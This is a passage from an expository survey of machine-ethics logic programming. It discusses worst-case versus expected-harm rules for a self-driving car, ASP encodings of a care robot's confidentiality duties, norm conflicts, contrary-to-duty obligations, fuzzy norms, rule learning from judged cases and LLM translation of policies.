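Both norms now have a weight of 1. Only one can apply at a time, so the car no longer has to break one to keep the other. While the cyclist question is still open, moving right has a penalty of 1 and not moving right has a penalty of 0. These penalties are the same whether they are calculated from the car's beliefs or from the facts, even if no cyclist is there.

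### Whether rewriting the norms helps

The rewritten norms are better instructions for the car because it can follow them using only what it already knows. They also make the calculation easier. Engesser and Ciabattoni show that a computer can quickly translate any local problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which a solver must satisfy some conditions and minimize the total weight of any others it breaks. Good MaxSAT solvers exist, but no one has yet tested the translation on real decisions. The translation also doesn't cover the original version of the car's problem, in which the worst case still matters.

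But when no cyclist is present, the car still blocks the emergency vehicle. The only change is that blocking it no longer counts as breaking a norm. The two standards agree because the fact-relative standard now depends on what the car believes instead of what is actually on the road.

False beliefs show the problem more clearly. Suppose a cyclist is there, but the car firmly believes that there isn't one. The results below follow from the definitions, although the paper doesn't work through this case:

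| Norms | Cost of moving right, by belief | Cost of moving right, by fact |
|---|---|---|
| About the cyclist | 0 | 2 |
| About the car's beliefs | 0 | 0 |

Under the original norms, the car moves right, but by the fact-relative cost, it should not have. The rewritten norms require the car to move right, and it moves into the cyclist without breaking any norm by either standard. The theorem doesn't apply because the problem isn't truthful, but the costs still agree because neither norm refers directly to the cyclist. Agreement between the standards is therefore not evidence that the car's beliefs are true.

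Truthfulness is also a weak requirement, because it doesn't require an agent to have any belief about the cyclist. A car with a broken sensor on its right side could complete every journey without forming one. It would be truthful, and it would never break the rewritten norms by refusing to make way.

The logic can't express an obligation to hold a particular belief, so it can't remedy false beliefs with a duty to find out. A programmer could write a duty to look to the right, since looking is an act. But the car's beliefs about the road are fixed before it chooses within a single decision problem, so looking would not change them. The car would have to look, update its beliefs and then solve a new problem.

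Rewriting the norms therefore shifts the problem to the quality of the agent's beliefs, which neither this logic nor the program for "The Wall" assesses. Both lack Parfit's evidence-relative standard. A programmer could reasonably have the car choose by the rewritten norms, then review its choice against the original ones. The review would show when the car had followed its instructions and still endangered somebody.

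### For and against planning for the worst

Engesser and Ciabattoni briefly defend using the worst case. They argue that assuming the best case would be unrealistic, and that averaging would be unjustified because the possible situations need not be equally likely. This objection applies to an average that weights every situation equally, but not to one that uses estimated probabilities. If the car's software can estimate the chance of a cyclist, ignoring that estimate needs a further reason.

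There are some good reasons to use a worst-case rule. The probability estimate may be unreliable, especially in unusual conditions. The cyclist bears the risk and has not agreed to it. The rule also gives the same answer whatever the probabilities are, so an engineer can check it without having to justify a particular estimate.

The drawback of the worst-case rule is that it counts a remote possibility as much as a likely one, so the car could move right only if it had completely ruled out a cyclist. If the car instead minimizes expected harm, it should move right whenever the chance of a cyclist is below 1/2. At a chance of 1%, moving right has an expected harm of 0.02, and not moving has an expected harm of 1. Someone who thinks hitting a cyclist is far worse than blocking an ambulance could raise the weight on hitting a cyclist from 2 to 1,000, and the car should then move only if the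 chance is below 1 in 1,000.

Caution can also favour moving right. Suppose the car can't rule out a stalled lorry ahead and has another norm, with weight 3, that requires it to move right if the lorry is there. The worst case for not moving right is now 1 + 3 = 4, compared with 2 for moving right. The car therefore moves right, no matter how unlikely the lorry is or how likely the cyclist is. This is a serious objection, because the decision depends on which remote possibilities the programmer thought to include.

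A more permissive rule excludes an act only if another is at least as good in every possible situation and better in some. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use a version of this rule, called dominance, for their subjective ought. In another of Horty's coin puzzles, a correct bet pays €10, a wrong bet pays nothing and not betting pays €5. Under a worst-case rule, the agent ought not to bet. Dominance permits both bets, because each pays more than €5 if the coin is the right way up. If not betting also paid €10, no bet could do better, and the agent ought not to bet. Dominance avoids an arbitrary choice, but it often doesn't settle what the agent ought to do. In the original car case, with no lorry, it permits both choices.

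*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) treats ignorance in almost the opposite way. It proposes an ethical logic in which an agent divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its illustrative example, an agent distributes water between two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. If the data from one community are very uncertain, the agent may lower that community's priority in proportion, so people could receive less water because their records are poor. If the car discounted its prohibition in the same way, an uncertainty of 0.7 would reduce the weight from 2 to 0.6. That is less than the penalty for blocking the emergency vehicle, so the car would move right because it knew too little about the cyclist. Despite its faults, the worst-case rule seems safer here because it doesn't give people less protection when the agent knows less about them.

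## Writing norms as rules

The car's norms took one line each because somebody had already worked out what they required. Most norms need more work. Suppose a care robot in a nursing home looks after a patient called Karli and must keep her health information confidential. If `tell(R)` means that the robot tells person R about her health, the simplest version is an integrity constraint:

```
false  ←  tell(R).
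```

This stops the robot from gossiping, but it also stops it from telling Karli's doctor that she has fainted.

### Exceptions and missing records

Default negation makes room for exceptions:

```
1.  false         ←  tell(R), not exception(R).
2.  exception(R)  ←  doctor(R).
3.  exception(R)  ←  consent(R).
```

The robot may now tell Karli's doctors and anyone she has agreed it can tell. If the nursing home later wants an exception for paramedics, the programmer can add a line without changing the others.

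The drawback is that an exception nobody recorded counts as absent. In line 1 this leads to silence, which is usually the safer mistake. But suppose the nursing home lets the robot talk to relatives unless Karli objects:

```
may_tell(R)  ←  relative(R), not objected(R).
```

If Karli objected to her brother and the nurse forgot to write it down, the robot may tell him.

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, combine default negation with strong negation. Strong negation, written `-p`, is true only if the program can derive that p is false. The two differ when the program has no information:

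| What the program contains | `not objected(brother)` | `-objected(brother)` |
|---|---|---|
| Karli objected | false | false |
| Nothing either way | true | false |
| Karli doesn't object | true | true |

If the rule contains `-objected(R)`, the robot waits until it has a record that Karli doesn't object. The car had a similar choice when it couldn't rule out a cyclist.

Demanding proof isn't always cautious, though. If the robot may speak to a paramedic only when it can derive that there is an emergency, a broken sensor could keep it quiet while Karli lies unconscious. The condition `not -emergency` would let it speak unless it could derive that there was no emergency. For each exception, the programmer must therefore decide whether wrongful disclosure or wrongful silence would be worse.

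Gupta and colleagues also turn norms into constraints. An obligation to do p becomes `false ← not p`, and a permission to do p becomes `false ← -p`. The encoding of permission seems wrong for an agent planning its own acts. If a robot is permitted to tell the doctor, the constraint rejects any answer set in which the program establishes that the robot doesn't tell him, but a permission should leave the robot free to say nothing.

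### Conflicts between norms

Karli now catches an infectious disease, and her daughter visits every day. The robot also has a duty to warn people at risk:

```
4.  false  ←  at_risk(R), not tell(R).
```

The daughter is not a doctor and Karli hasn't consented, so line 1 forbids telling her and line 4 forbids not telling her. The program therefore has no answer set, and the robot has no permitted course of action, not even doing nothing.

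*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes three standard legal policies for resolving conflicts between norms, which favour the later norm, the norm from the higher authority, and the more specific norm. In Horty's example of the last policy, a rule against eating with your fingers gives way to a rule that you should eat asparagus with them.

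The policies can disagree. Suppose Karli asks the robot not to tell anybody that she has stopped taking her tablets, but an older nursing home rule requires it to report missed tablets to the doctor on duty. Karli's request is more recent, the home's rule is more specific about who should be told, and it's debatable whether she or the home has more authority over her information. The programmer therefore makes another moral decision when choosing a policy.

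Joyce draws a graph in which a line joins each pair of conflicting norms, then looks for an important set of norms with no lines between them. In the basic version, the agent permanently drops the norms left out of that set. This would work badly in the daughter's case, because the robot would no longer keep Karli's secrets from anyone. Joyce's most advanced version avoids this with curtailment, which lets one norm limit another without removing it.

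A programmer can also state which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses AOPL, a language for writing an agent's permissions and obligations that can be translated into ASP. A rule marked "normally" can have exceptions, and `prefer(d1, d2)` makes rule d1 override rule d2 whenever d1's condition holds. Rules without "normally" override any "normally" rules they conflict with. If two "normally" rules conflict and the programmer states no preference, the program has one answer set that permits the act and another that forbids it. Tummala and Inclezan regard this as a flaw in the policy and assume in their framework that it doesn't occur.

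Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, allow the agent to break a norm at a cost. A weak constraint doesn't reject a solution in which its conditions hold, but adds a penalty. For the daughter, the programmer could replace lines 1 and 4 with these:

```
5.  :~ tell(daughter).                          [1@2]
6.  :~ at_risk(daughter), not tell(daughter).   [1@3]
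```

The first number in brackets is the violation's weight, and the second is its level. The solver minimizes the total weight of violations at the highest level and uses lower levels only to break ties. Here the robot warns the daughter, because failing to warn her is a level 3 violation and telling her is a level 2 violation. Hatschka and colleagues handle Plato's dilemma the same way. Somebody has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency, so they put the duty to help the child on a higher level than the promise.

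When norms are on separate levels, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one. If the robot could warn the daughter only through an announcement that the whole nursing home would hear, it would still make the announcement under lines 5 and 6, extended to every listener. To make the number of violations count, the programmer can put both norms on one level. If failing to warn has weight 3 and each person who overhears adds 1, the robot makes the announcement if two people would overhear, stays quiet if four would, and can do either if three would. Hatschka and colleagues suggest this method for cases where several minor duties together match a major one, but someone still has to choose the weights.

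### Duties that follow a violation

Weak constraints are also useful when somebody has already broken a norm. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises when another duty has been broken, such as a duty to tell Karli if the robot has let slip her diagnosis. Philosophers have found it surprisingly difficult to write these obligations in logic. The standard example, from Roderick Chisholm in 1963, has four sentences:

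1. Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

*On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) describes the four sentences as consistent and logically independent, which means that none of them follows from the others. Yet they become inconsistent in standard deontic logic, the best-known formal logic of duty. Write O for "it ought to be that", an arrow for "if ... then" and ¬ for "not":

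```
1.  O(go)
2.  O(go → tell)
3.  ¬go → O(¬tell)
4.  ¬go
```

Lines 1 and 2 together imply O(tell), because Jones ought to go, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them. Lines 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell). Standard deontic logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so the four lines are inconsistent.

Rewriting line 2 or line 3 removes the contradiction but makes that line redundant, although Chisholm's English sentence plainly adds something to the others. If line 2 becomes `go → O(tell)`, it follows from line 4, because line 4 makes the condition `go` false. If line 3 becomes `O(¬go → ¬tell)`, it follows from line 1.

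An integrity constraint doesn't help. If the program contains `false ← not go` and Jones doesn't go, it has no answer set, so it can't advise him about anything else. With weak constraints, it can:

```
1.  :~ not go.         [1@2]
2.  :~ go, not tell.   [1@2]
3.  :~ not go, tell.   [1@2]
```

| What Jones does | Constraints he breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells them | none | 0 |
| Goes without telling them | 2 | 1 |
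| Stays at home and says nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Stays at home but says he is coming | 1 and 3 | 2 |

The best plan is to go and tell them. Once it's a fact that Jones isn't going, only the last two rows remain, and the program recommends saying nothing. The cost of 1 shows that he has still done wrong. With equal weights, going unannounced is as bad as not going. If that seems too harsh, the programmer can raise the weight of the first constraint.

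This program simplifies the method of Hatschka and colleagues, who put the costs on missing obligations instead of missing acts. Their rules also reject any answer set in which the agent doesn't perform a duty. Both methods give the same costs for Chisholm's example, but under their method a duty that Jones breaks never appears in the answer set, so anyone reviewing his conduct would have to infer it from the cost.

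Hatschka and colleagues warn against writing a contrary-to-duty obligation as an exception, which would let the robot reveal Karli's diagnosis as long as it tells her afterwards. They illustrate the problem with rules for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white, and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. A white fence inland is better than a green one but still breaks the first rule, whereas it would break no rule if whiteness were an exception. Being by the sea is an exception to both the ban on fences and the duty to paint the fence white, so the programmer has to mention the sea in both constraints.

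Hatschka and colleagues then used their method to filter the moves of a Pac-Man player with added ethical rules. They report performance comparable to earlier work, with ethically preferable results.

### Norms that change

Karli may change her mind about who should know what. A program can adapt to such changes by switching whole rules on and off. In QUALM, each rule has a name, and the programmer can activate a rule by adding its name to the program. Saptawijaya and Pereira demonstrate this with a robot that must rescue a princess by fighting either a giant spider or a human ninja. The robot survives a fight only if its score against that guard is above 0.6, and it scores 0.4 against the spider and 0.7 against the ninja.

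With no moral rule switched on, the robot doesn't intend to save the princess. A utilitarian rule, which requires it to survive, makes it fight the ninja. The princess then forbids it to kill a human, so no plan remains and it gives up. Finally, she switches on a "knight" rule that requires a rescue whatever the danger, and the robot fights the spider and dies.

The example shows that updating requires no changes to the rest of the program, but also that it matters who can update. A visitor shouldn't be able to switch off Karli's confidentiality by asking the robot. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes eFLINT, a programming language for norms that distinguishes between what people can physically do, what they may do, and what they have the institutional power to do. Institutional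 power is the ability to change somebody's rights or duties, as when signing a purchase agreement creates a duty to pay. Karli's son can physically say "you may tell me", but if he has no power to waive her confidentiality, his words don't change the robot's duties.

Switching a whole rule off is also too crude if Karli only wants to let her husband know about her prescriptions. She comes from Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, where she gives an AI agent a series of partly conflicting instructions. The agent keeps all of them, with the order in which she gave them, and works out which apply before it carries out a plan. By default it assumes either that everything is forbidden unless permitted or that everything is permitted unless forbidden. Olson and colleagues recommend the stricter assumption for sensitive acts such as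 sharing personal information. It gives these results:

| Karli's instructions | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | tell her husband about prescriptions, and nothing else |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children", then "Do not share my medical records" | share nothing |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", in either order | share everything except prescriptions with her husband |
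| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | share her records unless this upsets him |

A permission overrides a prohibition only if Karli gives it later and it falls entirely within what the prohibition covers. Otherwise, the prohibition wins wherever they overlap. This protects her privacy well, but it can lead the agent to misread her. If she forbids sharing, then makes an exception for her husband, then repeats the original ban as a reminder, the repetition cancels the exception. And if she forbids telling her husband about her prescriptions and later says that the agent may share all her records with anyone, the agent still can't tell him about them. Both results follow from theorems that Olson and colleagues prove about the rules, though they acknowledge that inferring what Karli believes from what she says gives only an estimate.

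Olson and colleagues tested the approach with SocialBot, which answers questions about what users like. SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 artificial dialogues, each containing two preferences, two norms and a question from another user. This is good evidence that the software follows the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules capture what people mean, because the researchers supplied the expected answers. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then permits it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the expected answer is "I can't say", though Plato might well have meant to let Socrates hear about the juice.

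The system also treats an obligation as a permission. When Karli says that the agent must share her health conditions with her children, the agent may tell them but has no reason to. It follows only one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh her instructions against the nursing home's.

### Vague terms

The robot's duty of confidence might have another exception, when silence would cause serious harm. A program can apply this exception only if the programmer defines "serious".

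The simplest definition is a sharp threshold, such as any injury that needs at least 24 hours in hospital. Anyone can check whether the robot has followed it. But under this rule, an injury that needs 23 hours gives the robot no reason to speak, and hardly anyone thinks one more hour makes such a difference.

Adding probabilities would help a robot that doesn't know what will happen. P-log, for example, could calculate that silence has a 0.3 chance of leading to an injury above the threshold. But a probability wouldn't help the robot judge an injury that will certainly take 23 hours to treat.

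In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose representing norms in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. In their example, a user asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should do so unless she is undressed, in which case it should refuse unless she is highly distressed. They rewrite this rule as a chain of if-then-else statements, because a sentence with several "unless" clauses can be ambiguous.

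The user rates how much each type of clothing contributes to her being dressed. A dress gets 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a top 0.4 and socks 0.1, and she counts as dressed when the total reaches 0.8. Assadi and Inverardi point out that these ratings aren't probabilities. In winter she is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but the sundress makes her fully dressed and the socks don't. A second pair of socks doesn't make her more dressed, so only the highest rating of each type counts. A top and trousers add up to 0.9, which is enough.

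The robot estimates her distress from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. Each reading can be, for example, partly medium and partly high. A table of rules assigns low, medium or high distress (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) to every combination of readings. Each rule's weight is the degree to which its least satisfied condition is true, and the final score is the weighted average of the rules' distress values. In the published example the score is 0.635, and the robot opens the curtains because it treats anything above 0.6 as high distress.

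The robot still has a sharp threshold, because it must either open the curtains or leave them closed. A user with a score of 0.59 would get the opposite treatment from one with 0.61. Fuzzy logic usefully lets the score rise gradually and combine several signs of distress, but it only changes where the threshold falls. The choice of 0.6 is also doubtful. Assadi and Inverardi say that scores above it are mostly high distress, but 0.635 is closer to the medium value of 0.5 than to the high value of 0.8. If only medium and high rules apply, their formula gives the medium ones 55% of the weight at that score.

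A degree of truth isn't a degree of belief, even when both are 0.6. Imagine two cases in which the robot is deciding whether to break Karli's confidence:

- Silence will certainly leave her with a broken wrist, and "this harm is serious" is true to degree 0.6.
- Silence will either kill her, with probability 0.6, or do nothing.

More information could settle the second case but not the first, where the robot can already predict exactly what will happen. The numbers also combine differently. In the first case, a common fuzzy rule takes the lower of two degrees, so "the harm is serious and it isn't serious" is true to degree 0.4. In the second, that contradiction has probability 0. A robot that stored both cases as 0.6 would have no basis for choosing between calling a doctor for more information and deciding at once.

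An agent may need both the probability of a harm and its degree of seriousness. If silence is equally likely to cause a broken wrist (seriousness 0.6) or a bruise (0.1), the expected seriousness is 0.35. Using this figure to choose an act requires the further assumption that the degrees measure how much each harm matters.

The distress score confuses uncertainty about the cause of a reading with the degree of distress. A user's heart may be racing because she is frightened or because she has just exercised, but the program converts the reading directly into a degree of distress.

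### Penalties and deliberate violations

Even a carefully written norm has to allow for violations. Van Binsbergen and colleagues argue that software can't enforce any legal system so completely that nobody can break its rules. People interpret the same norm differently, norms conflict, and some duties depend on acts that software can't or shouldn't force anyone to perform. They conclude that a system must be able to notice violations and respond with penalties or compensation.

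Tummala and Inclezan go further and let an agent plan to break rules. They argue that an agent on a rescue mission may have to break some rules to succeed, and that policymakers could use rule-breaking agents to simulate how people respond to a policy. An earlier framework by Harders and Inclezan had a "risky" mode for emergencies, but it chose the shortest plan and ignored the policy, so it did not distinguish slightly exceeding a speed limit from driving through a group of pedestrians.

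The new language, AOPL-P, attaches penalty points to rules. In a simplified version of one example, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and gets three points if it doesn't:

```
r6(L) :  obl(stop(L))  if  pedestrians_crossing(L).
penalty(r6(L), 3).
```

A translator turns the policy into ASP. For each step of a plan, the program works out which rules apply, which of them the car breaks and how many points it gets. In non-emergency mode, the solver first minimizes the points and then the travel time. In emergency mode, it minimizes time first. Because the program records every broken rule by name, a person can see why a plan scored badly, which would be harder with a plain list of weak constraints.

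For one journey, the published plans are as follows:

| Mode | Plan | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | ignore a "Do not enter" sign and speed on all four roads | 15 | 30 |
| Non-emergency | take a longer legal route and wait for a school bus | 0 | 67 |

The emergency plan doesn't seem to be the best under the published rules. The car drives at 85 mph on two roads and 45 mph on the other two. At 85 mph on all four, it would take 20 time units and still get 15 points, because both speeds are in the highest penalty band. Perhaps the program doesn't allow 85 mph on every road.

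Putting time first also means that any time saving, however small, justifies a violation. An emergency car would incur 15 penalty points to arrive one time unit sooner, and a care robot with the same priorities would reveal anything about Karli to save a second. Tummala and Inclezan mention a variant that sets a time limit and then minimizes penalties among the plans that meet it. This variant suits most emergencies much better, because arriving in time usually matters more than arriving as early as possible.

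They also recognise that three points is too small a penalty for endangering people. They suggest raising it to, say, 50 for rules that protect pedestrians and schoolchildren, and adding an integrity constraint that excludes any plan that incurs it. The constraint provides the protection, because an emergency car would otherwise incur 50 points as readily as three. For trolley-style dilemmas, in which every option harms somebody, they propose replacing the integrity constraint with a weak constraint at the highest level, so that the agent minimises the harm.

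Tummala and Inclezan compared the framework with the earlier one in two settings. In 14 scenarios about moving through a building with locked doors and fires, the new framework found plans of the same length in less than half a second, while the earlier one took two to three and a half seconds. In 13 traffic scenarios, the new framework was slower, taking between 3.6 and 18.6 seconds while the earlier one took less than two, mainly because it also had to choose a speed for each road. A later improvement reduced the new framework's time to between 2.6 and 6 seconds.

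The traffic plans were better, however. In one scenario, pedestrians were crossing the car's route. The new program stopped for them even in emergency mode, but the old one drove on. The experiments show that the software applies the penalties as intended, but not that the penalties are right. Tummala and Inclezan say that experts in ethics and traffic regulation should set them.

Points alone also don't specify what an agent should do after a violation. A penalty may correctly make the robot reveal Karli's diagnosis only as a last resort to save her daughter from infection, but the robot still ought to tell Karli afterwards. The robot needs a contrary-to-duty rule for this, as well as the penalty.

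### Endless exceptions

The robot's duty began as one line and now has exceptions for doctors, paramedics, people Karli has consented to, visitors at risk and serious harm. Each exception has its own exceptions. The doctor may be Karli's former husband, visiting for personal reasons. She may have consented while confused by a fever. A court order requiring the robot to answer may be forged.

This suggests the general objection that moral rules have no finite list of exceptions. Whatever list the programmer writes, some case will fall outside it, and the program will apply the rule there with the same confidence as in any other case. Olson and colleagues accept part of the objection, saying that it would be difficult, if not impossible, to state all the exceptions to our norms in advance. Philosophers known as moral particularists go further and doubt that morality depends on general rules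 at all.

One reply is that nobody needs a complete list of exceptions. People follow rules such as "keep a patient's secrets" without being able to say when the rules fail, and they revise their judgment when they notice something unusual. Defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, works similarly. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) extends the idea by giving each conditional obligation its own constraints and allowing defaults about the facts that trigger it. For example, the robot could assume that somebody wearing a hospital badge works there, and drop that assumption if it learns that the badge is stolen.

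Defeasible reasoning is a good answer to the claim that rules with unlisted exceptions are useless, but it doesn't explain how the robot can act well the first time it meets such an exception. A person who has never thought about former husbands may still see that something is wrong when one asks for Karli's records, but the program can't detect the problem unless somebody has written a rule that makes the marriage relevant. Defeasible reasoning makes it easy to correct the program after it has given him the records, but doesn't prevent that first disclosure.

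A programmer might have the robot ask a nurse whenever its rules don't settle a case. AOPL makes such cases easy to find, because it distinguishes acts that the policy permits, acts that it prohibits and acts that it neither permits nor prohibits. But an overlooked exception usually looks like an ordinary case, so the robot wouldn't ask. The former husband, for example, is a doctor, and the rules permit telling doctors.

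Another reply is to restrict what the agent does. SocialBot shares only preferences about food, drink and academic subjects, so Olson and colleagues could test every combination they considered relevant. If a care robot could disclose only twenty facts to ten people, a nurse could review all 200 possible disclosures. But the right answer also depends on the circumstances, which restricting the robot doesn't limit. Ten circumstances that may or may not hold, such as a fever or a court order, would turn the 200 cases into 204,800.

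If the robot can only pass messages to the nurse on duty, the nurse deals with the former husband and the forged court order, and the robot needs very few rules. The objection then applies to much less of the robot's behaviour, but only because a person makes most of the moral judgments. That may be acceptable in a well-staffed nursing home, but much less so if Karli lived alone and the robot found her unconscious, with a neighbour at the door asking what medicine she takes.

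## Where the rules and numbers come from and how they are checked

If no nurse is on duty when the neighbour asks about Karli's medicine, the care robot can rely only on its program. Programmers can choose the rules and numbers in that program themselves, ask experts for them, have a computer learn them from cases that people have judged, or have a language model translate them from written policies.

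### What programmers and experts supply

The programmers wrote most of the rules and numbers in the trolley programs themselves. This is quick, and it was enough for Han and colleagues, who wanted to show how a decision changes with the probabilities. The danger is that a guess and a measurement look the same in a program. The jury program sets the chance that Ian was running at 0.4, and the line would look the same if that number came from a thousand recorded accidents.

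In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) also object that Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs rely on the programmer to state what each act leads to and which outcomes are wrong. Every case therefore needs its own program, and two programs may contradict each other. QUALM partly meets this objection because it works out from causal rules whether a harm was a means to an end, but the programmer still writes those rules case by case.

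An expert may have better numbers, and careful questioning can reveal inconsistencies in them. Suppose an expert on railway accidents says that each person on Hank's track has a 60% chance of getting help, 40% of those who get help still die, everyone without help dies, and each person's overall risk of death is 50%. The first three answers imply a risk of 64%, so at least one of the four is wrong. The same questions would not reveal mistakes if the answers were consistent with each other.

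When experts disagree, a programmer may average their estimates, but the result can depend on when the averaging happens. Say one expert puts each person's risk of death at 0.4 and another at 0.88. The average is 0.64, which makes the probability that all five die 0.107, and under the 2012 rule Hank watches. If the programmer instead calculates that probability for each expert first, the results are 0.010 and 0.528, which average 0.269, and under the same rule Hank throws the switch. Using expected deaths avoids the problem because the average is 3.2 either way.

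Experts can disagree even more about rules. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders separately turned the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act into formal rules. The coders then agreed on a list of terms and tried again.

| Agreement between coders | Terms | Rules |
|---|---|---|
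| Working separately, identical wording | 0–10% | 0% |
| Working separately, same meaning | about 50% | about 3% |
| With an agreed list of terms, identical wording | 30–56% | 10–30% |
| With an agreed list of terms, same meaning | 85% | 26–53% |

Even with shared terms, the coders agreed on the meaning of only about half the rules at best. Horner and colleagues explain that every encoding is an interpretation, and that only a court can give an authoritative one, and only for the provisions that come before it. There is no equivalent court to give an authoritative interpretation of moral norms.

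### Learning rules from judged cases

People who can't state a rule may still be able to judge cases. Inductive logic programming starts from such judgments. The programmer supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and the computer looks for general rules that cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones.

In their 2019 paper, Dyoub and colleagues apply this method to a customer-service chatbot. A trainer enters questions and answers and marks each answer as unethical or not. A learning program called ILED revises its rules as the cases arrive. These are the first five of its six cases:

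| Case | What the trainer records about the answer | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no evidence supports it | unethical |
| 2 | evidence supports it | not unethical |
| 3 | it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical |
| 4 | it exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical |
| 5 | it does neither | not unethical |

In case 1, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight. ILED's first rule is far too general, since it makes every answer unethical. Case 2 contradicts that rule, so ILED adds a condition about evidence. By the end of case 4 it has two rules, which case 5 leaves unchanged. With shorter names, they are:

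```
unethical(A)  ←  answer(A), no_evidence(A).
unethical(A)  ←  answer(A), false_belief(A).
```

These rules cover cases 1 and 3 and exclude the other three, but other rules would do so too. For example, the second rule could also require the answer to exploit emotions, as the answer in case 3 does. The two versions give different results for a calm answer that spreads a false belief, and none of the cases shows which version is right.

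Case 4 shows how a doubtful judgment becomes a rule. Dyoub and colleagues introduce the example by saying it is unethical to manipulate customers through fear, anger or sadness. Yet the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions, so the resulting rule allows the chatbot to frighten customers as long as its claims are true and it has evidence for them. ILED can't detect the conflict between this judgment and the stated principle because the principle was not in its input.

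The programmer also decides which features a learned rule may use, here evidence, false beliefs and emotions. No number of judged cases would teach a care robot to be careful with Karli's former husband if the case descriptions left out marriage.

In their 2020 paper, Dyoub and colleagues argue that the method suits ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can read. They cite an experiment in which participants couldn't work out a relation from the data, but could apply the definition that a system of this kind had learned. A reviewer of the chatbot could see at once that fear doesn't appear in its rules. But the chatbot was a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples, and Dyoub and colleagues left testing it in real conversations to later work.

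Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson began using inductive logic programming for ethics in 2004. Dyoub and colleagues describe four of the Andersons' systems. W.D. follows the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that ethical decisions involve several duties instead of one absolute principle. MedEthEx advises on medical dilemmas, EthEl reminds patients to take their medication, and GenEth extends the method to other domains. W.D., MedEthEx and EthEl learn a relation, `supersedes(A1, A2)`, which means that act A1 is preferable to act A2. The systems weight the duties and choose the act that satisfies them best overall.

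Such a system still needs people's judgments, as an invented example shows. A patient refuses a tablet, and the robot can either accept this or call a doctor. The programmer scores the harm that a call would prevent on a scale from 0 to 3. Ethicists judge that the robot should accept the refusal at a score of 1 and call at a score of 3. A learned rule could set the threshold for calling at 2 or at 3, since both fit the judged cases equally well. Somebody must also estimate this score for each new patient, so the learned rule depends on estimates as much as a handwritten one would.

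Learning rules is harder when ethicists disagree. If two of them give opposite verdicts on cases with identical descriptions, no rule can agree with both. The programmer might ask what each noticed, since the descriptions may omit something that matters. If that fails, the programmer can discard the case or follow the majority.

Following the majority can produce a rule that none of the judges accepts. Suppose one judge objects to any answer that frightens customers, another objects to any answer without evidence, and the third objects to neither. Only an answer with both faults gets a majority of votes against it, so the computer learns that frightening customers is wrong only when the answer also lacks evidence.

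Dyoub and colleagues want ethicists to approve machine-generated rules by consensus. This would probably catch a rule that nobody holds, but it would leave the agent without a rule wherever the ethicists remained divided. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that experts are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental moral questions. They add that people largely agree on what to do in many ordinary situations, so the difficulty matters less for a robot with routine tasks.

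### Translating norms with language models

Writing rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages of law a day. A large language model can draft rules much faster. The researcher gives the model a policy, usually with instructions and a few sample translations, and it returns formal rules. Most of the recent tests use laws and institutional policies, for which reference answers exist.

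*PolicyKG* (2026) tests an early step in translation, recognising whether a sentence states an obligation, a permission or some other kind of norm. Mistral 7B, a small model, classified 86.9% of 443 policy rules correctly. It did worst on permissions and misclassified 22 of 75 as obligations, partly because "may" can express either permission or possibility. The system produces constraints for checking data instead of a logic program, but the mistake would be just as harmful in a logic program. A care robot with this error would be required to tell Karli's husband about her prescriptions when she had only permitted it to.

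Horner and colleagues had language models translate whole rules from an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic, a language in which one rule can override another. They used 22 passages on complaints, for which experts had already written 52 rules. OpenAI's o3 model wrote 57 rules, of which 36 matched an expert's rule in both conditions and conclusion, so it reproduced 69% of the expert rules. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on 44 other passages also matched 36, but wrote only 45 rules. Both models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

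One translation listed four conditions under which a supplier may close a complaint but omitted the rule that the supplier must otherwise keep it open. A program that allows whatever it doesn't forbid would then let a supplier close any complaint. Other translations joined alternatives with "and" instead of "or", or added unnecessary conditions. Some rules depended on compliance with another clause, but the translation of that clause used different terms, so the program couldn't establish that the supplier had complied.

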